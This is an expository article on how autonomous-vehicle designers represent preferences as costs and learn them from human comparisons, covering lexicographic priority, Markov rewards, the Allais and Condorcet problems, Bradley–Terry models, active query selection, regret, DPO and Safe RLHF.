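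Transitivity can also fail, though less obviously. A cyclist may see no difference in safety between a pass at 1.50 m and one at 1.45 m, or between 1.45 m and 1.40 m, and so on down to SQUEEZE's 0.60 m. If each step leaves the cost unchanged, the first and last passes have the same cost, though she would never call them equally safe. One solution is to give each pass two numbers that mark the ends of a range, and to count one pass as worse than another only if its range lies entirely beyond the other's. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) studies when preferences of this kind can be represented this way. Alternatively, a designer can raise the cost slightly at each step and treat the cyclist's indifference as a limit of her eyesight. That seems right for clearance, because the small steps add up to a difference she cares about.

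An actual cycle is more serious. Suppose a driver prefers CROSS to WAIT, SQUEEZE to CROSS, and WAIT to SQUEEZE. Decision theorists object that she would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option she started with and less money. A planner with the same preferences that compares two manoeuvres at a time could keep switching plans behind the cyclist and never settle on one.

### Strict priority

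Many designers want some rules to outrank others absolutely. *Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, treats avoiding a collision as so much more important than obeying a traffic rule that no amount of compliance can make up for a crash. Strict priority works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. It is complete and transitive, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that no real-valued function represents it when the quantities vary continuously.

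No cost function can match a ranking that orders trips by collision risk and uses delay only to break ties. If one did, then at any given risk, a trip without delay would have a lower cost than one with a minute's delay, so each level of risk would occupy an interval of the number line between these two costs. Intervals for different risks could not overlap, because any trip at the lower risk would have a lower cost than any trip at the higher risk. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level of risk would have its own fraction. But fractions can be put in an endless list (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on), while the levels of risk form a continuous range, and Georg Cantor proved that the points of such a range cannot be listed. There are therefore too few fractions for each level of risk to have its own.

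*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) states Debreu's general condition for representing a ranking with numbers. When there are uncountably many options, this is possible exactly when some countable subset has a member between any two of the remaining options that differ in rank. Strict priority over continuous quantities fails this condition, so no numeric function can represent it, even though it is a complete and transitive ordering. It is the standard example of such an ordering, and *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) also uses it.

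The proof depends on infinitely fine measurement, which no car has. Suppose violations of two rules are each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the planner gives the higher-priority rule a weight of 101 and the lower-priority rule a weight of 1. Each additional point on the higher-priority rule adds 101 to the cost, and a better score on the lower-priority rule can reduce it by at most 100, so the weighted sum reproduces strict priority exactly.

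More rules and finer scores need larger weights. A third rule above these two needs a weight of 101 × 101 = 10,201. With eight rules the largest possible total is about 10¹⁶, and the 64-bit number format that most software uses cannot represent every whole number up to that size exactly. If the two scores had steps of a hundredth instead of one, the higher rule's weight would have to exceed 10,000, since a hundredth on that rule must outweigh 100 on the lower one. Penlington and colleagues show that for any two trajectories some finite weights give the right order, but that in general no finite weights do so for all pairs at once. Very large weights also make the usual optimisation methods unstable. So in practice Debreu's result is a numerical nuisance that designers can often limit.

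Chance is a bigger problem than precision. Suppose a planner minimises expected cost, with a weight of 101 on the higher-priority violation and 1 on delay. A one-in-a-thousand chance of one unit of the violation adds 0.001 × 101 = 0.101 to the expected cost, while a unit of delay adds 1. The planner therefore takes the risk to avoid the delay, and does so for any risk below one in 101. Raising the weight to a million only lowers that limit to one in a million, whereas strict priority forbids the trade however small the risk.

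The weights were chosen to produce the right order, and averages are unreliable when the numbers only represent an order. The Stanford entry gives an example with four options, numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even gamble between the options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between those numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the order the same, but the second gamble now averages 5, which is higher than the first.

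No choice of weights can express strict priority in one number, because strict priority breaks the continuity axiom. This happens even with only three outcomes: arriving, staying parked and crashing. The risk of crashing can take any value between 0 and 1, and for a driver who puts avoiding crashes strictly first, no value above 0 is low enough to make setting off as good as staying parked. *Continuity and catastrophic risk* points out that someone can value outcomes on a continuous scale and still have preferences over gambles that break the axiom. A good score for finished trajectories therefore does not determine how to score risks.

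Should a car have such preferences? Many people feel that they would never accept a chance of death in exchange for $10, but the Stanford entry argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, which is a gamble of that kind. Another argument against such preferences uses a series of small steps. Most drivers accept a tiny risk of a scratched door to save a minute. Instead of that risk, they would accept a much smaller risk of a bruise, then a still smaller risk of a broken arm, and eventually an extremely small risk of death. If each exchange is acceptable and preferences are transitive, it is also acceptable to take that risk of death to save a minute.

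Under strict priority, a car would accept any delay to reduce risk by any amount. It would follow the cyclist for an hour to cut a risk from one in a billion to one in two billion, and on most days it would not drive at all. The Act requires much less. Its standard is "acceptably" safe driving with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, which allows some risk to remain.

Wongpiromsarn avoids the extreme result by counting only the part of a risk that exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, all manoeuvres below it rank equally on the collision rule and are compared on delay or comfort. Above the threshold the priority is as strict as before, so a manoeuvre at 1.01 in a million loses to one at 0.99, however much delay the safer one causes. That may be tolerable for a rule that a regulator has to enforce, but it is an odd description of what people care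 about.

A designer who wants strict priority under risk can use a list of numbers instead of a single one. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a list of expected utilities that represents such preferences, where a lower entry matters only if the higher ones are tied. The impossibility therefore applies only to representing strict priority with a single number, and hardly anyone would defend strict priority in its pure form.

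### Adding up a drive

Reinforcement learning normally requires more than a number for each trajectory. The number also has to be a sum of rewards, one for each moment:

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here s₁ is the first state (situation), a₁ is the action taken in it, and s₂ is the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step.

Some simple requirements do not fit this form. For example, a car approaches a T-junction where left and right lead equally well to its destination, and it signals a few seconds before turning. Either turn is fine if it matches the signal, but turning the other way could kill a motorcyclist. Turning left must therefore have the higher reward after a left signal, and turning right must have it after a right signal. If the state records only positions and speeds, it is the same at the moment of turning whichever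 way the car signalled. Each turn then has the same reward after either signal, so the rewards cannot meet both conditions.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture. This is true whether tasks are described as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does.

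At the T-junction, the designer can easily fix the problem by adding the indicator to the state and a cost for turning against it. Adding memory also works in many less obvious cases. Suppose a viewer judges a drive by its single closest pass, as the cyclists in the opening example probably would. Adding up the shortfalls in clearance doesn't measure this, but the designer can include the largest shortfall so far in the state and charge the car only for increases in it. Passes that fall 0.3 m, 0.6 m and 0.4 m short then incur charges of 0.3, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the worst shortfall of 0.6 m, whereas a plain sum would give 1.3. Ten passes that each fall 9 cm short now cost 0.09 in total, while nine passes at full clearance and one at 60 cm cost 0.9, so the two sets no longer look equally safe.

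In the extreme case, the state contains the whole history of the drive, and the car receives its entire score at the end. Any score for a finite trajectory can then be written as a sum in which every term but the last is zero. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes learning very hard in practice because the number of possible histories is enormous and the car gets no feedback until the drive ends. Knox and colleagues think such delayed feedback is part of what tempts designers to use reward shaping.

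The theorem rules out sums of costs over a given state, but designers choose the state and can add memory of earlier events to it. For judgements about a single drive, the obstacle is usually how much memory this takes. Extra memory cannot help with judgements about a policy that cannot be made from any single drive, such as whether a fleet spreads its risks fairly.

### The same average, with different disasters

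People who complain that averages hide disasters are often objecting to the figures being averaged. A cost proportional to deaths treats one minibus crash that kills twenty people as equal to twenty crashes that kill one person each. If people consider the minibus crash worse, a designer can give it more than twenty times the cost of a crash with one death. The planner still minimises an expected cost, and the preferences still satisfy all four axioms. The theorem does not require cost to be proportional to deaths, money or any physical quantity.

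A preference for certainty cannot be repaired in this way. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices, which the Stanford entry presents with these prizes:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $2,400 for certain | 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

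Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 per cent chance of $2,500 in the second. The second choice differs from the first only in that a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 has been replaced, in both options, by a 66 per cent chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, a change common to both options should not affect the choice. No assignment of values to the three prizes gives both popular answers a higher average value than their alternatives.

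The equivalent in driving is caring more about eliminating a risk than about reducing it by the same amount. A passenger might accept a ten-minute delay to bring the risk of a crash from 1 in 100,000 down to zero, but not to bring it from 67 in 100,000 down to 66. If a crash has a fixed cost, both reductions lower the expected cost equally, so no value for that cost can match the passenger's preferences.

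Whether a car should match human preferences is a separate question. The Stanford entry notes that many people find independence compelling as a rule of rational choice and also see nothing irrational in Allais's pattern. For a manufacturer planning millions of trips, the case for independence looks strong. Each reduction prevents one crash in every 100,000 trips, and that benefit is the same whatever the initial risk. A company that accepted more delay to eliminate a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount would prevent fewer crashes for the same total delay.

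Fairness gives a better reason to depart from independence. Under the sixth draft principle, a vehicle should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose human drivers injure 10 cyclists and 10 pedestrians in a million trips. One policy would injure 12 cyclists and 2 pedestrians, and another would injure 2 cyclists and 12 pedestrians. Each policy makes the roads safer overall but raises the risk for one group. A fleet that uses each policy on half of its trips would injure 7 of each, fewer than human drivers do in either group. A regulator could reasonably prefer this mixed fleet to either policy alone. But if the cost function scores single trips, the mixed fleet's expected cost is the average of the two policies' expected costs, so it can never be lower than both.

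A designer can meet the principle by limiting the expected injuries in each group, a constraint of the kind described at the start. The designer can also keep one number but stop averaging over all outcomes. Wongpiromsarn's rules allow a plan to be scored by its worst case, or by the average of its worst few per cent of outcomes. Both options are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that people who break the axioms are not minimising an expected cost.

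### Comparisons need an ordering too

Asking people which trajectory is safer can capture judgments that a cost function cannot. A questionnaire with a "cannot say" button can record that the dog and the parked car have no ranking, and a person's answers to all three questions about CROSS, WAIT and SQUEEZE can reveal a cycle. Many learning methods then discard this information. A forced choice removes the option of leaving a pair unranked, and the Bradley–Terry model treats people's answers as noisy reflections of hidden scores, which always form a complete and transitive ordering.

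Comparisons between finished trajectories also leave out risk. Suppose a viewer watches a recording of SQUEEZE in which nothing goes wrong and ranks it below WAIT. Her ranking doesn't show how large a chance of hitting the cyclist she would accept to save 30 seconds, so someone would have to ask her about probabilities to find out.

The combined answers of several people can lack a consistent ordering even when each person's own answers have one. Suppose the three people affected by the overtaking manoeuvre rank it as follows.

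| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | SQUEEZE | CROSS | WAIT |
| Cyclist | CROSS | WAIT | SQUEEZE |
| Oncoming driver | WAIT | SQUEEZE | CROSS |

The passenger wants to make progress. The cyclist wants the car to pass, provided that it leaves enough room, and the oncoming driver wants it to stay on its own side of the road. Two of the three prefer SQUEEZE to CROSS, two prefer CROSS to WAIT, and two prefer WAIT to SQUEEZE. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these nine answers gives all three manoeuvres the same score, so a planner that relied on it would have no reason to avoid SQUEEZE, which passes the cyclist at 0.6 m.

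## From comparisons to a learned cost

A cyclist who rates SQUEEZE 3 out of 10 today might rate it 5 next week, after watching some worse passes. Her choice between SQUEEZE and WAIT is less likely to change, because she sees both clips together and doesn't need a scale. Most work on learned costs relies on this difference, and *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) starts from it.

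The contrast between comparisons and scores is probably sharpest for danger. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) argues for using comparisons to judge driving risk because calibrated scores are hard to obtain. Someone who watches a near miss can't tell whether the chance of a crash was 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, but may well know that it was higher than in another clip. Demonstrations also avoid scores, but people do not always want a car to drive as they do. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) cite evidence in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that people want the car to be more timid than they are.

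### Turning choices into costs

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone found a way to turn choices into distances on a scale. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, so two items that are close together sometimes swap places. His method relies on this inconsistency to measure distance. The more often people disagree about which of two crimes is worse, for example, the closer the crimes must be in seriousness.

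Most reward learning uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Written for costs, it gives the probability that a viewer prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(A) − C(B)))

where C is the cost. Equal costs give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as B becomes more expensive than A. The costs of the three manoeuvres behind the cyclist were 2.2 for CROSS, 3.0 for WAIT and 4.5 for SQUEEZE.

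| Pair | Difference in cost | Probability of preferring the first | Loss if the viewer picks the first | Loss if she picks the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROSS, WAIT | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| WAIT, SQUEEZE | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| CROSS, SQUEEZE | 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

The loss in the last two columns measures how badly a cost function predicts an answer. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the viewer's answer, so less probable answers have a higher loss. Suppose a viewer prefers CROSS to WAIT, WAIT to SQUEEZE and CROSS to SQUEEZE. The total loss for these three answers is 0.67 with the engineer's original weights and 5.41 with the weights that made SQUEEZE the lowest-cost manoeuvre. A learning algorithm starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the total. The same loss works if the cost function is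 a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

The model can also be wrong. In the model, the odds of preferring CROSS to WAIT are 2.2 to 1 and the odds of preferring WAIT to SQUEEZE are 4.5 to 1, so the odds of preferring CROSS to SQUEEZE must be the product of the two, about 10 to 1. If viewers picked CROSS over SQUEEZE only seven times in ten, no three costs would fit all three comparisons.

### What the answers cannot fix

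Adding 10 to every cost gives 12.2, 13.0 and 14.5 but leaves every probability in the table unchanged, because the 10 cancels in each cost difference. The zero point of a learned cost is therefore arbitrary. Comparisons alone cannot determine the cost at which driving becomes unsafe, so safety labels are needed to set that threshold.

Doubling every cost does change the probabilities, raising CROSS's chance of beating WAIT from 0.69 to 0.83. But keeping the costs the same and halving the noise in viewers' answers, because they pay more attention, has the same effect. Only the ratio of cost to noise affects the answers, and nobody can observe the two separately.

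Neither ambiguity affects which of the three manoeuvres has the lowest cost. But the scale matters once an engineer adds the learned cost to another term, such as a hand-written penalty for fuel use. Doubling the learned cost then halves the relative weight of fuel, and comparisons about safety cannot determine the right weight, however many there are.

A constant can also do harm if it is added to the cost of each second instead of each trajectory. Researchers usually show clips of equal length and learn a cost for each moment. Adding 0.1 per second then adds 1 to every ten-second clip, which changes no answer. But whole trips differ in length, so the extra 0.1 penalizes delay and widens the gap between CROSS and WAIT by 2.8. Subtracting a constant can even make the cost of each second negative, so that the best policy is never to arrive. In *Models of human preference for learning reward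 functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had this problem with both simulated and human answers, and policies performed catastrophically until the researchers added a fix.

They also prove that perfectly consistent answers can contain too little information. Suppose a car can wait, for a reward of 0, or attempt an overtake that is equally likely to gain x or lose 10. The overtake is worth attempting only if x is more than 10. But a viewer who never makes mistakes ranks the successful overtake above waiting, and waiting above the failed one, whether x is 9 or 11. A few mistakes would help, because their frequency depends on the size of the differences in reward.

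However, ordinary comparisons barely constrain the size of the crash penalty, the number that the audited reward functions got most badly wrong, because almost everyone correctly prefers an uneventful trip to a crash. If the cost assigned to a crash is 10 higher than that of the uneventful trip, the formula already predicts this answer with a probability of 0.99995, and raising the difference to 1,000 improves the fit by almost nothing.

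### Choosing the next pair

Random pairs of clips waste much of a viewer's time because many of her answers are predictable. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for driving that computes a new pair after each answer. The method assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of features. In the two-dimensional driving simulator used in this line of work, the features measure the car's lane-keeping, speed, heading and distance from another car.

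The algorithm maintains a probability distribution over the possible weights. It limits their overall size, because multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. After each answer, it lowers the probability of every set of weights that made the answer unlikely. It then searches for the pair of trajectories that will remove as much of the distribution as possible, whichever one the viewer picks. It computes the steering and acceleration for these trajectories itself, within the limits of the car's physics, so they need not come from a library of recordings.

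The cyclist example shows what makes a good question. Suppose the cost function adds 0.1 for each second of delay and an unknown amount between 0 and 2 for each second over the centre line. CROSS has a lower cost than WAIT only if that amount is below 0.7, so an error-free answer removes either 35 or 65 per cent of the range. If CROSS spent only 2.8 seconds over the line, the two manoeuvres would have equal costs at an amount of 1, and either answer would remove half the range. The algorithm would choose the second question because the least it could remove is 50 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the first.

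In simulated driving, the method of Sadigh and colleagues reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose questions actively or did not compute their own trajectories. They then studied real people, whose learned reward functions were similar to one another. Bıyık and Sadigh later found much the same and attribute the agreement to the task, which mostly captures ordinary driving. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues suspect that the agreement comes from the choice of features, since people who disagree about something that no feature measures may still end up with similar weights.

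### At most one bit

The answer to a two-option question carries at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Ten perfect answers could narrow the penalty for a second over the line from an interval of width 2 to one of width about 0.002.

Real answers carry less than one bit of information. Suppose the algorithm assigns equal probability to two sets of weights. If the viewer would prefer CROSS with probability 0.69 under one set and 0.31 under the other, her answer provides 0.11 bits on average. If the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.09, it provides 0.56 bits. The algorithm therefore learns more from questions whose answers it cannot predict but that the viewer finds easy.

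Choosing the question that removes as much of the distribution as possible does not guarantee a useful answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Splitting the range in half leads to a choice between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, which no passenger can tell apart. They also proved that showing the same clip twice is an optimal question by the 2017 criterion. A viewer picks either copy with probability 0.5 whatever her weights, so every set of weights loses half its probability. This removes as much as possible in total, but the relative probabilities stay the same, so the algorithm learns nothing.

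Their replacement criterion, information gain, subtracts the viewer's expected uncertainty from the algorithm's:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, the uncertainty of an answer in bits. Showing the same clip twice scores 1 − 1 = 0. An evenly balanced question that the viewer can answer without hesitation scores 1 − 0 = 1. By the same criterion, questioning should stop when the best remaining question is worth less than the effort of answering it.

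In a study with 15 people in simulation and 12 watching a physical robot arm, participants found the information-gain questions easier. For driving, they also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart. Simulated viewers made fewer wrong choices when they had an "About Equal" button. The model uses that answer as evidence that the two costs are close, which is wrong when a viewer presses the button because she cannot rank a dog against a parked car.

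In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving simulator comparison, computing good questions one at a time took 79 seconds per question, so a viewer would have spent most of a session waiting. Computing ten at once cut the average to about 5 seconds. The ten most informative questions tend to be near-duplicates, so Bıyık and Sadigh's best method starts with 200 informative candidates and repeatedly discards the less informative of the two most similar ones until ten remain. In principle, a batch needs more answers than asking one question at a time, because the algorithm cannot use the first answer to improve the second question.

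Ten people then answered 150 such questions each. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving in a scenario where the speed was fixed and the system only steered. Eight of the ten had very similar weights. Of the other two, one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses and would accept them to keep up speed. A learned cost reproduces these preferences as accurately as any others, which is a good reason not to let one passenger's answers set the collision penalty.

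### Costs that are not weighted sums

In a weighted sum, an extra 10 cm of clearance has the same value at 60 cm as at 3 m, unless an engineer designs a feature to prevent this. The opening example used such a feature, missing clearance, which stops counting at 1.5 m. But the engineer then has to know where to put the limit, which the comparisons were supposed to help determine.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, drop the weighted sum. They assume only that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, and they express this assumption with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves and surfaces. Each answer changes the estimated reward of the two trajectories compared and, to a lesser extent, of others like them. Adding a constant to every reward would not change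 the answers, so the method sets the reward of one arbitrary trajectory to zero. It keeps Thurstone's bell curve as its model of noise instead of using the Bradley–Terry formula. For computational reasons it needs a short list of features, which somebody still has to choose. Neural networks are more flexible, but according to the same paper they typically need tens of thousands of comparisons.

Katz and colleagues kept four hand-written features for driving and let a small neural network learn a fifth. They showed 15 licensed drivers 100 pairs each to train the model, then a common set of 75 pairs to test it. The learned feature improved prediction accuracy by 2 to 21 per cent for all but one driver. The exception was the driver whose answers the four original features already predicted best.

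Katz and colleagues also found that informative questions can be absurd. In one pair of trajectories chosen for information gain, the car either crashed into its neighbour repeatedly or left the road and drove backwards. Answers to such questions show how a person weighs collisions against leaving the road, but they are a poor guide to how she wants a car to drive on an ordinary trip. They therefore drew two plausible but clearly different sets of weights and showed the best trajectory for each.

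### Starting with a demonstration

A single demonstration contains much more than one bit, since it shows speed, position and timing, but people demonstrate some things carelessly. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues use demonstrations for a rough first estimate and comparisons to refine it. They prove that, in their model, this order yields at least as much information as the reverse, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the algorithm can choose better questions once it has an estimate. In simulated driving, one demonstration and 10 comparisons matched the accuracy of 30 comparisons alone.

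Fifteen people also trained a physical robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the arm did the task better after the training that included comparisons. With demonstrations alone, the algorithm often gave too much weight to avoiding an obstacle, and when the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training, the arm sometimes did not try to reach its goal. However, participants did not find the comparisons significantly easier to give, partly because each took about 45 seconds to compute.

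Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, measured the effort with a standard questionnaire, again for a robot arm. Comparisons required far less physical effort than guiding the arm by hand, averaging 3.8 against 31.7. The difference in overall workload was small enough to be due to chance. Since a driver does not push the car by hand, the saving is presumably even smaller for driving.

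### What a viewer judges in a clip

The formula needs a cost for each clip, and nearly all the work so far takes it to be the sum of the costs inside the clip. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge clips this way. They propose that a viewer judges how far each action falls short of the best one available, which they call regret. For a clip without chance events,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

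where V is the highest total reward that the car could still earn from that point on.

They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and drives at the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash, when the car can no longer avoid it. In the second, the car is already heading for the wall and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape −5 and everything else 0.

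| Clip | Reward in the clip | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

If viewers add up the rewards in each clip, they should have a 0.993 probability of preferring the car that is about to crash. If they judge by regret, they should almost always prefer the car that escapes, as most people surely would.

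Regret can also separate good decisions from good luck. An overtake on a blind bend may look harmless in a clip because no car happened to be coming, and it earns a higher sum of rewards than waiting. When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares the average results of the two actions, so the overtake scores badly even when it succeeds. Under this model, viewers' comparisons contain information about risk, provided they judge the decision and not the outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that instructions may influence which they do.

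To test the two accounts, the researchers had people compare short clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. With the first set of comparisons, the usual model produced policies worse than moving at random, so they collected a second set purely to help that model. The final data set contains 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model still predicted the answers better and led to better policies.

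A grid is very different from a road, and the participants had first learned what every event was worth. To judge regret in real traffic, a viewer has to know what the car could have done, such as whether it could have stopped in time on a wet surface. Passengers often won't know this, though an expert may. Regret is also harder to compute, because V depends on the reward function that the algorithm is trying to learn.

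### Training a policy straight from pairs

Contrastive preference learning, which a team including Knox and Sadigh introduced in 2023, avoids that computation. It applies to policies that choose actions with some randomness, favoring good actions over bad ones. In the best such policy, the logarithm of an action's probability is proportional to minus its regret, so the algorithm can use log-probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula in place of regrets. Training raises the probability of the steering and braking in the preferred clip relative to those in the rejected one. The algorithm never fits a cost function or searches for the best policy under it.

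Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in the same year, starts from a policy that already works reasonably well, the reference policy. It assumes that the aim is a low expected cost without straying too far from the reference. The best policy π then has a known form:

π(τ) ∝ π_ref(τ) × exp(−C(τ)/β)

A small β lets the policy move further from the reference π_ref. Solving for the cost gives C(τ) = −β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)), plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory in a given situation. The constant is very hard to calculate, but comparisons are insensitive to constants, so it drops out. What was a weakness of comparisons as a measurement makes this method practical. The loss for preferring A to B becomes

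−log σ(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the algorithm adjusts the policy directly.

Suppose the reference policy waits behind half of all cyclists and chooses CROSS and SQUEEZE a quarter of the time each. With β = 1, and answers that follow the costs in the earlier table, the trained policy chooses CROSS 50 per cent of the time, WAIT 45 per cent, and SQUEEZE, which passes the cyclist at 0.6 m, 5 per cent. Halving β reduces SQUEEZE to 0.7 per cent, but no positive β removes it. A car that always took the most probable manoeuvre would choose CROSS. A constraint would remove SQUEEZE regardless of the probabilities.

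Driving researchers have taken up this approach quickly. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), methods that train driving policies on preferences usually don't use an explicit reward model. They differ mainly in where their pairs come from and how they adapt the loss. DriveDPO uses a formula to pick the better trajectory, VL-DPO has a vision-language model generate the pairs, and another method learns from rankings of several trajectories. None of these methods requires a person to compare anything, and the survey stresses that the result depends on how well the pairs reflect real human preferences.

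Skipping the separate cost function removes a stage of training but gives up some flexibility. An engineer can use a learned cost with a different planner, add a constraint or raise the weight on clearance without collecting new answers, whereas a policy trained directly on pairs has no such weight to raise. The formula above still gives an implied cost for any trajectory, so an auditor could check how it ranks a crash against staying parked, but only relative to the reference policy.

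### Fewer questions since 2025

Recent research has considerably reduced the number of answers needed, at least when they come from simulated people. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train neural-network rewards with 60 questions instead of tens of thousands. Choosing informative questions requires an estimate of which parts of the network are still uncertain, and tracking this for every parameter takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik track it along only 200 directions in the space of parameters and update the estimate after each answer without going back to earlier ones. Training took about a fifth as long as with the common alternative, which trains several networks and compares their outputs to find where they differ.

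Across 12 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and navigating mazes, this method predicted held-out answers at least as well as the other methods tested. The resulting policies did as well as, or slightly worse than, those trained on the true reward, though policies from the other methods did about equally well. The answers in these tests came from a formula with Bradley–Terry noise. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowd workers instead, none of the methods predicted them well. They attribute this to differences between the workers, since their method assumes that all the answers come from one person.

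*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) illustrates in simulation how much choosing the questions can help. With random questions, an algorithm needed 958 to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10 per cent. Choosing them by information gain reduced this to 563, and a newer rule called Boundary Lookahead reduced it to 413. Noisier answers raised all three numbers but increased the relative advantage of choosing well.

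*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of clips that people should find easy to compare. It favours clips in which a robot arm moves a lot, and pairs in which the arm moves in clearly different directions. Together with a new exploration method, this raised the average success rate on six simulated tasks to 97 per cent, compared with 53 to 70 per cent for five earlier methods. But in the main experiments, a script answered the comparisons using the true reward. Every pair is equally easy for a script, so these results don't include any benefit from asking people easier questions.

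Unlike these three studies, *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) involves driving, and it doesn't use questions. The system scores the passenger's emotions during each drive and assumes that she prefers the drive with the higher average score. It learns her weights from these inferred comparisons, so she never has to recall and compare two whole trips. The passengers in the experiments were simulated. With real passengers, the assumption would be risky for safety in particular, because a passenger looking at her phone stays calm through a near miss.

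Merker and colleagues tested their method on people. The method first infers from a person's demonstrations which features she attended to and which she neglected, and discards what the demonstrations seemed to imply about the neglected ones. Its questions then focus on the neglected features. In simulations of a robot arm, the learned rewards were on average 13 per cent better than with standard active learning after five questions, and 11 per cent better after ten. The largest gain was 31 per cent, after four questions.

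In their study, 12 people taught a simulated arm to carry a mug of coffee, answering ten questions per task. The new starting estimate and a short explanation of what to look at each significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. But a viewer who attends to a single feature stops weighing it against the others. In the simulations, when only one feature needed attention, explanations helped at first and then made the result worse as the number of answers grew. One participant was not sure "how much to prioritize" the feature over other factors. Someone told to watch only the clearance in clips of CROSS, WAIT and SQUEEZE could teach a car that more room is better, but not how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth.

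## Marking where unsafe begins and how bad it is

When viewers rank CROSS, WAIT and SQUEEZE from best to worst, their ranking doesn't show which of them a car may do. Setting a maximum cost doesn't solve this either, because the cost adds together how badly the car did its job and how much danger it caused, and a limit on the total can't separate the two. In the opening example, CROSS has a cost of 2.2, while WAIT has a cost of 3.0 because it loses 30 seconds. A designer who thinks driving on the wrong side of the road is too dangerous would need a limit below 2.2 to ban CROSS. That limit would also ban WAIT, although staying behind the cyclist is probably the safest thing the car can do.

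One remedy is to ask about progress and danger separately, and to add a safety label for each trajectory. A viewer might answer like this:

| | Progress | Safety | Safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQUEEZE | Best | Worst | No |
| CROSS | Second | Second | Yes |
| WAIT | Worst | Best | Yes |

A learning algorithm can then fit a reward to the answers about progress and a cost to the answers about safety, and use the labels to find the limit on that cost.

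This arrangement comes from language models, where Josef Dai and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A clear answer to someone who wants to pick a neighbour's lock is both helpful and harmful, so a single preference between two answers would not separate the two qualities. According to Gong, Varakantham and Kumar's *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2026), Safe RLHF uses one set of comparisons for the reward, another for the cost, and a safety label for every response. It then trains the model to maximise reward while keeping the cost within the limit. Gong and colleagues doubt that the method carries over directly to vehicles and robots, because it treats a language model's answer as a single decision, whereas a car makes a long run of decisions in which small errors build up.

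### A comparison with an imagined trajectory

Li and colleagues treat a safety label as a pairwise comparison in disguise. The viewer compares the trajectory with an imagined one that lies exactly on the limit, and calls it safe if it is the better of the two. If the imagined trajectory has a cost of zero, the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C))

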